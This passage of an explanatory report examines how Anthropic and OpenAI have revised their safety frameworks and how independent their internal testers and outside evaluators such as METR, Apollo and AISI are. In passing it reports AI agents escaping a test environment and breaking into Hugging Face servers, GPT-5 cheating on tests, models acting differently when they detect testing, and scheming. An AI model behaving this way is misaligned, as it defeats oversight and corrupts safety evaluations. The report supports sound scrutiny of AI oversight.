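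The same review found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required safety buffer, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement to estimate how abilities would grow, arguing that nobody could yet calculate a precise buffer. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, saying that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That was probably true, but the change removed a point at which people other than the testers could decide what a test result would mean. The revision also tightened the policy in one respect, by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

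In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Less than two months later it moved to a higher safety level for the first time.

The shortest gap between a rule change and a model release came that May. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was Anthropic's name for a stricter set of safeguards, including security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On May 14, Anthropic changed the rule so that this security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Eight days later, on May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first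 model it held to ASL-3.

Anthropic argued that the change made little difference to the danger. It said the main worry at that level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied on social media that he welcomed the safeguards, but that quietly weakening the requirements at the last minute is not how a safety policy is supposed to work. Both can be right, but nothing in Anthropic's argument depended on the launch date, so it could have made the change well before the standard was about to apply to a model.

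The largest change came on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that under the earlier versions Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

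Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Newer models had appeared by the time longer laboratory studies finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers not currently possible. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but had rejected that as contrary to the policy's intent.

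That last point deserves some credit, because an openly abandoned promise is easier to criticise than a hollow one. Anthropic also said in the announcement that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for automated research. The rewrite removed the duty to pause. It was not a way to avoid the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would require, because Anthropic had already volunteered to write one. Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, told Time magazine that the change was understandable, but he worried that without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that raised an alarm.

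Revisions since then have tightened some checks and loosened others. In April 2026 the LTBT gained the power to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to track the danger better. In July it narrowed access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but began requiring the public version to disclose every redaction.

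### A threshold that kept moving until Anthropic met it

Anthropic rewrote the threshold for automated AI research twice in those months. The February text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could have meant doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified the pace, which is harder to double because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. In its example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic described the April changes as minor clarifications on its website, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the policy's changelog.

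In July Anthropic added a requirement that progress be accelerating. The threshold would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace flat. Anthropic explained that it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a flat trend gives less reason to expect one.

The new wording took effect on July 8. METR later reviewed the models that Anthropic had as of July 15, with access to unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private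 report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, disagreed, concluding from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

On November 10, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, and waiting for proof would have been worse, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. The July rewording probably didn't delay the announcement by much, since everyone involved agreed that progress was speeding up, but it is hard to be sure because Anthropic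 redacted some of the forecasts that METR saw.

Before February 2026, Anthropic would have had to pause if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Now crossing one without them leads to planned measures, including ambitious security research, comprehensive records of critical development work, and outside review of risk reports. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still evaluating the implications.

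In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei (2026), has since added voluntary steps that he hopes to formalise. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day limit is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. The limit is also easier to withdraw than a rule in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because changing the policy requires a board vote.

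### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four dangers, including persuasion, and barred the release of any model that scored above "medium" on any of them after safeguards. By early 2025 OpenAI had rated several models, including o1, as medium on persuasion, the highest rating that still allowed release. The second version, from April 2025, removed persuasion from the list.

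OpenAI said it downgraded persuasion because the risk did not fit its new criteria for severe harm and called for solutions across society, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. The company said it would continue to ban political manipulation in its usage rules and to investigate influence operations. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the downgrade was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming.

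The first reason is partly circular, because OpenAI wrote the criteria in the same revision in which it used them to exclude persuasion, but it is still defensible. A propaganda campaign rarely kills thousands of people in a way that anyone can trace to one model, and a rule that tracks everything can distract from the worst cases. The stronger objection is that OpenAI removed the limit when its models were one level below it. Manipulation then returned in the 2026 legal framework, so an outside rule-maker had more influence over this definition than OpenAI's critics did.

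Much of this timing has an innocent explanation, since companies learn most about a threshold when their models get near it. The direction of the changes is more informative than their dates. Most of the changes that relieved a company of an imminent duty loosened the rule, while the clearest tightening gave Anthropic's trust new powers concerning reviews and reports.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

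Both OpenAI and Anthropic have rules that take competitors' actions into account. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

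Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 60%. OpenAI could in principle lower its own to 61%. If the rival then dropped to 40%, OpenAI could go down to 41%. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival prevents OpenAI from being the worst, but lets the least careful developer set the minimum. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this decline, but it gets easier to satisfy as the rival gets more reckless, because attackers who can already use the weaker model gain little from a second one.

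Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, since outsiders can check whether it happened. But even when nobody invokes the clause, OpenAI's SAG also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic's clauses start from the opposite end. Its basic plans apply whatever others do, and it promises more in certain circumstances:

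- If it has a model over the automated-research threshold, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying.

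The first two commit Anthropic to stopping, but they will seldom apply. Several companies are close to the frontier, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that it is alone there, and a single careless competitor would release it from the second commitment. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its judgement.

The argument for such clauses is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful companies and lose its own influence over safety. Anthropic relied on this argument in February while acknowledging that the situation "has not yet arisen". The argument might well be right, but every developer can say the same about the others, and the people who assess whether it applies would lose money by stopping. Google DeepMind's framework has a looser version, under which its adoption of some safeguards may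 depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Anthropic has one protection that OpenAI lacks. Normally the CEO and RSO approve the risk report, but if an argument about competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve it. This takes the final say away from the executives when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. Anthropic must also explain publicly how it compared itself with competitors when the risk across the industry is high and it relies on that comparison.

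### Would an explicit risk threshold leave less room?

Instead of a capability threshold, a rule can use a risk threshold, which puts a figure on acceptable risk, like the risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues propose. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare the two kinds of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They give the example of a risk threshold under which the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

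OpenAI's figures for severe harm are only half of a risk threshold, because they specify how bad an outcome must be but not how likely it may be. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For an attack that would kill 3,000 people, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 means 30 expected deaths a year, and a chance of 1 in a million means 0.003. A company could accept either chance as sufficiently low without changing its framework.

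Koessler and her colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because capability is only a proxy for the harm people care about. But nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those.

A risk threshold gives whoever defines it less room to loosen the rule unnoticed. Anyone can see a change from "1 in a million" to "1 in 10,000", but it takes an expert to see the effect of redefining "double the rate of progress". A company that had published a risk threshold would also have had to show how excluding insiders from a security standard, or testing less often, affected its risk estimate. But, as with the US military's risk levels, much then depends on whoever makes the estimate. With so little data, an outsider would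 struggle to show that an estimate just below the limit was wrong.

Precise capability thresholds have the same weakness in a milder form. Anthropic's factor of 2 is as clear a number as any in these policies, yet informed people disagreed about whether 1.97 was really above the threshold. They could argue about it because the number was public and METR had seen the data. A company would gain much less from publishing a risk threshold if it produced all the estimates itself. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the thresholds, leaving companies to produce only the estimates.

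## How independent are the people who measure risk inside a company?

Most of the risk estimates come from a developer's own employees. Their pay, and often the value of their shares, depends on a company that may lose money if they find a risk.

### From a trained model to a release decision

Testing usually starts before training ends, on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. The work then goes roughly like this at a large developer:

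1. Automated tests. The safety team gives the model hundreds of set tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. It often uses a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a refusal hides what the model can do.
2. Expert probing. Biologists, security specialists and others spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help out of the model, which developers call red-teaming.
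3. A report on capabilities. The team writes up the results and gives its view on which thresholds the model may have crossed.
4. A report on safeguards. If the model may have crossed a threshold, the team tests the filters, monitoring and security, and estimates the residual risk.
5. Review. A group such as OpenAI's SAG reads the reports, can ask for more tests, and makes a recommendation to the executives who decide.

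The safety team has a lot of say over which tests to run, and at Anthropic it has had more since the company stopped specifying the tests in its policy. But the team rarely controls the schedule, which can limit which tests are possible. Suppose training ends on June 1 and managers have planned the launch for June 22. Automated tests take three days, red-teaming takes two weeks, and a laboratory trial comparing novices with and without the model takes eight weeks. The team can finish the first two and have four days left to write its reports, but it can't complete the trial before the launch, even though nobody forbade it.

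Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, not with each release. If it decides that a model used only internally poses much greater risks from sabotage or automated research than earlier models did, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Employees may already be using the model by the time it does. The next full report has to discuss whether such decisions still seem reasonable, which is useful but comes too late to stop a bad one.

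### Where the testers sit

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the criticism, judge whether the assessment is adequate, and decide what to do about the model. Afterwards they must send the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This lets directors see what the staff objected to, which NASA's top officials could not do before the Challenger launch. However, the two executives who judge the quality of the measurement also decide whether to accept the risk.

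Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Evan Hubinger announced in January 2024. The team looks for ways that Anthropic's methods for making models safe, and its tests of those methods, could fail. In 2025 it reviewed the company's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The team resembles the second line in a bank and has the same limitation, because its members work for the company whose safety claims they challenge.

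Google DeepMind described a stricter separation between testers and developers in its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models. The developers ran their own tests during training, but a group outside the development team ran separate "assurance evaluations" at major milestones. That group withheld its test questions and shared only general findings, so the developers could not train the model to pass. Both groups still worked for Google, but a developer under deadline pressure could not easily influence the result.

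OpenAI has changed its arrangements more often. In August 2026 a spokesperson told The Next Web, a technology news site, that the research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company had moved safety back into research in July. If the head of safety now reports to the head of research, the testers and the builders share a manager, though one several levels above most of them. The SAG is the closest thing OpenAI has to an internal challenger, and the CEO or a delegate appoints its members.

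### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing resources. According to Lawfare, OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, almost as soon as its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and, as Fortune (2024) reported, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised computing power. This case falls under the National Research Council's heading of financial independence, because a team that must ask for each allocation of computing power can't do work that its managers decline to fund.

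OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved the team's work into other departments. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. According to the newsletter Memorandum, another newsletter, Platformer, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team.

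These teams mostly did research or gave advice. Closing them removed people who might have challenged the company but did not directly affect the testing of models before release. The Preparedness team did that testing, so changes to that team affect measurement more directly. OpenAI set it up in 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The main sources for its later history are Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published in April 2025, and The Next Web.

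| Period | Head of Preparedness | Next job at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | Research on reasoning |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Intern on a healthcare team |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Work on the implications of self-improving AI |

OpenAI told its staff that Mądry was taking a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job seemed much less prominent. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there with any real power. Candela announced his move to healthcare on LinkedIn about three weeks after it happened. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had put safety governance under the SAG and spread the preparedness work across several teams.

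None of this proves that anyone removed a head of Preparedness for an unwelcome finding. Candela described the change as a return to hands-on work after years in management. But a tester who wants to delay a launch needs standing with the executives, which is hard to build when the job keeps changing hands. Turnover also makes it harder for staff to know who is responsible for what. Another former employee told Obsolete that, even from inside, it was never clear what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

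### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the risks it covered, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its expected stock market listing.

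OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Its spokesperson told The Next Web that it had "strong research leaders" in each area, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, different senior people now handle different risks. The dispute is over whether those people still form a team, which is partly a question of wording. Reporting to one head of safety leaves testers more independent than reporting to several product managers, so if OpenAI's account is right, the testers kept more independence than "disbanded" suggests.

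The timing attracted criticism. In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the SAG in 2025, among the other senior people leaving. It also cites a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" in the teams responsible for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend.

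There is a serious argument for spreading safety work among the teams that build products and models. A central team can accumulate warnings that nobody acts on, and its members may not know the systems well enough to see what is wrong. A cyber specialist who sits with the engineers can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. The Next Web notes that many security organisations have made the same move and called it an improvement. The argument also fits the Red Book committee's finding that separate organisations led to delays and poorer communication.

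The argument is stronger for building safeguards than for measuring risk. Working next to the product team helps an engineer design a filter, but it is much less helpful to someone who has to report that the filter isn't good enough, and who must then disappoint the colleagues they sit beside. Splitting the work by subject also makes it easier to miss dangers that involve more than one subject. The Hugging Face break-in involved both hacking skill and agents acting in ways nobody had authorised, so a cyber expert and an alignment expert might each have noticed only part of it.

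In early August, soon after the reported change, OpenAI slowed work on a model because its cyber abilities had reached the Critical threshold. Evidently, someone there could still report bad news and get the company to act on it. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and much of the testing may have happened under the old arrangement.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with its upcoming o3 model, whereas testing of GPT-4 had taken about six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

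An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced. The company had also told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

Both accounts could be accurate. Tasks that once took a team weeks can now run on a computer in an afternoon, so having fewer days doesn't necessarily mean less testing. Automation saves much less time when experts need to learn a model's weaknesses, or when a trial follows novices through weeks of laboratory work. AISI's results on computing budgets also show how far a short test can underestimate a model. To judge whether o3's testers had enough time, an outsider would need to know what they tried and whether the scores had stopped rising, not just the number of days they had.

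Which version of a model gets tested also matters. According to the Financial Times, critics complained that OpenAI had run some tests on earlier checkpoints rather than the versions it released. OpenAI replied that they were basically identical. That is often plausible, but a late round of training can change a model's behavior, and testers can only confirm that the difference is small by testing both.

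Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised a related objection to the April 2025 framework, though he welcomed it overall. He pointed out that OpenAI had quietly dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models with extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Testing these versions gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

A developer can also decide that a model does not need a published assessment. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". It had earlier released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing a report that described the tool as a frontier model. By mid-April, Google had still not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had already released and which many people considered the most capable model available. A developer may still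 have run the tests, but without a report outsiders can't check them, and the safety team loses one of its few ways to put a finding on record.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all worked on assessing risk. Korbak had investigated why some of OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Balesni worked on alignment tests, and Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

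OpenAI's first statement accused the three safety researchers it had dismissed of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). A week later, after the researchers had published a letter, the company described a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details.

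The researchers addressed their letter to the SAG, the SSC (the board committee that oversees safety decisions) and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. The letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives a different explanation for each person:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was writing its rules for that investigation as it went along, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Korbak wrote separately on X that OpenAI had given his way of communicating with METR as the reason for his dismissal.
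- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He did this in discussion with executives and board members, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

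They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their own work. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI's statement gives one reason for three dismissals, while the letter describes three quite different situations, one of which involved no outside organisation. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, and the researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct well. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reported a middle position from Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but argued that OpenAI needed to specify what kind of information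 could justify a step as drastic as dismissal. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a security breach or an inconvenient working relationship.

The dismissals can affect the people who remain even if OpenAI was right. Korbak and colleagues argue that if employees can be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, they all have to guess where the limit is. A tester who is unsure whether it is safe to show a worrying result to an outside expert will probably keep it inside the company.

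The letter asks OpenAI to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and not to develop models that are harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring. It also asks for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI would give up little by granting this last request, and clear rules would also help protect its secrets.

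### A resignation over the pace of work

David Robinson's resignation became public two days after the first report of the dismissals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported no connection between the two. Robinson left by choice and had a different complaint.

Robinson had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson described former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but criticized the company because it "sprints from one launch to the next" and relies on trial and error, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases a system,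 looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems get more capable.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, the essay also says that in three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. In one of the essay's examples, monitoring software raised an alarm during a training run, but the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it. The monitoring had worked, but there was no quick way to turn a warning into a decision.

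OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Some suspicious readers wanted everyone who resigns from an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they own or have sold. That would be useful to know, but it has little bearing on whether Robinson's description is accurate.

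The passages news outlets quoted are about haste and missing expertise, not executives suppressing results. If Robinson is right, giving the testers a different manager would not be enough, because they would still have too little time and lack skills that other industries have built up over decades. The complaint is not limited to OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026).

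### Channels for raising concerns

Both companies have internal policies for employees who think something is going wrong. Anthropic's covers suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, analyzed an earlier version and found that people could report anonymously through an outside software provider. It also found that outside research partners and evaluators seemed to be eligible. The policy did not cover other kinds of misconduct, which Anthropic handled in unpublished policies. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

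Reports go to the RSO, so an employee who believes a release broke the rules may be complaining to the person who approved it. Anthropic anticipated this in the 2024 version of its scaling policy, which called for a way to take complaints about the RSO's conduct to the board.

OpenAI has a broader policy on raising concerns, which covers the law, company rules and AI safety. It prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees have also had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. The current text has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns, which makes sense because a dangerous decision may not break any rule. Drew reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's revision followed similar steps by Anthropic and could put pressure on other developers.

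Policies like these have limited force by themselves. AIWI explains that they do not normally give employees rights they can enforce in court, and most US technology companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason. Whistleblower laws add some protection. AIWI also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Using an internal channel therefore does not guarantee protection from retaliation, though the figure is not evidence that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people probably report internally first.

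Shares can discourage criticism too. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after Vox reported them.

The October dismissals exposed a different gap. A policy on raising concerns protects someone who makes a complaint, but by Korbak's account, talking to METR was his job, so he was not making one. If a company decides that an employee in that position shared too much, it can treat the matter as a breach of confidentiality, and its ban on retaliation may not apply.

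## Can outside evaluators do the measuring instead?

An outside evaluator can report a danger without risking a job at the company that built the model. But the developer may still control what the evaluator sees, how long the work lasts and what the public learns from it. Five conditions determine how independent an evaluation really is:

1. Access. The evaluator can test the model, read internal evidence such as training and monitoring records, and talk to staff.
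2. Time. The work lasts long enough for test scores to stop rising and for the evaluator to ask follow-up questions.
3. Publication. The evaluator can publish unwelcome findings and the evidence for them.
4. Payment. The evaluator's income does not depend on the developer.
5. Selection. Someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator and its staff.

### What the main evaluators have seen

The nonprofit METR has tested models in partnership with their developers, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has also tested models such as DeepSeek-R1 after release, without the developer's involvement. A developer can't easily prevent such a test, but it comes too late to affect the release and reveals little about how the company trains and monitors its models.

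Testing alone can also leave an evaluator unsure whether a low score means that a model lacks an ability or is holding back. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) shows that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose but had cheated in many cases. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. The answers filled gaps that testing could not, but METR was relying on OpenAI's word.

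METR saw much more for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it privately how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version. METR wants to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to product launches, so it can also cover models that companies keep for themselves.

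Outside evaluators have also found problems during short visits. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had also spent three weeks.

Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before launch, the usual practice until recently, misses much of this danger. A scheming model could do damage inside the company long before release, and the outcome would depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Models can also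 notice when they are being tested. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, described in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), showed that this awareness changes how they behave.

The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, come closer to meeting the conditions on payment and selection, because governments fund them and appoint their staff. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. It also reported that it had given AISI prototype safeguards against biological misuse and model versions with some protections removed, and that AISI had sent back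 more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. However, both institutes needed the company's consent to see unreleased systems.

### METR's objections to Anthropic's February 2026 report

Reviewing a developer's argument takes less work than measuring the risk from scratch. The developer writes the argument, and the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports it. METR first did this for Anthropic with a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

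METR's review (2026), published on May 8, was more critical. It covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were badly framed. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

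METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". This could matter in a survey of 20 people, where each answer accounts for five percentage points. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, when AI could speed research up a great deal, and so add to the danger, well before that point.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public accounts of the model automating an important field.

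Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, so METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one that took the expected changes into account. In the second, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed both the original sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and a revised version it received on March 3. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what the evaluator objected to before the developer revised the report.

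The May review was useful, but it came about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If METR had found the risk was high, people would already have been using the model for months.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This came to roughly 28 person-weeks of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

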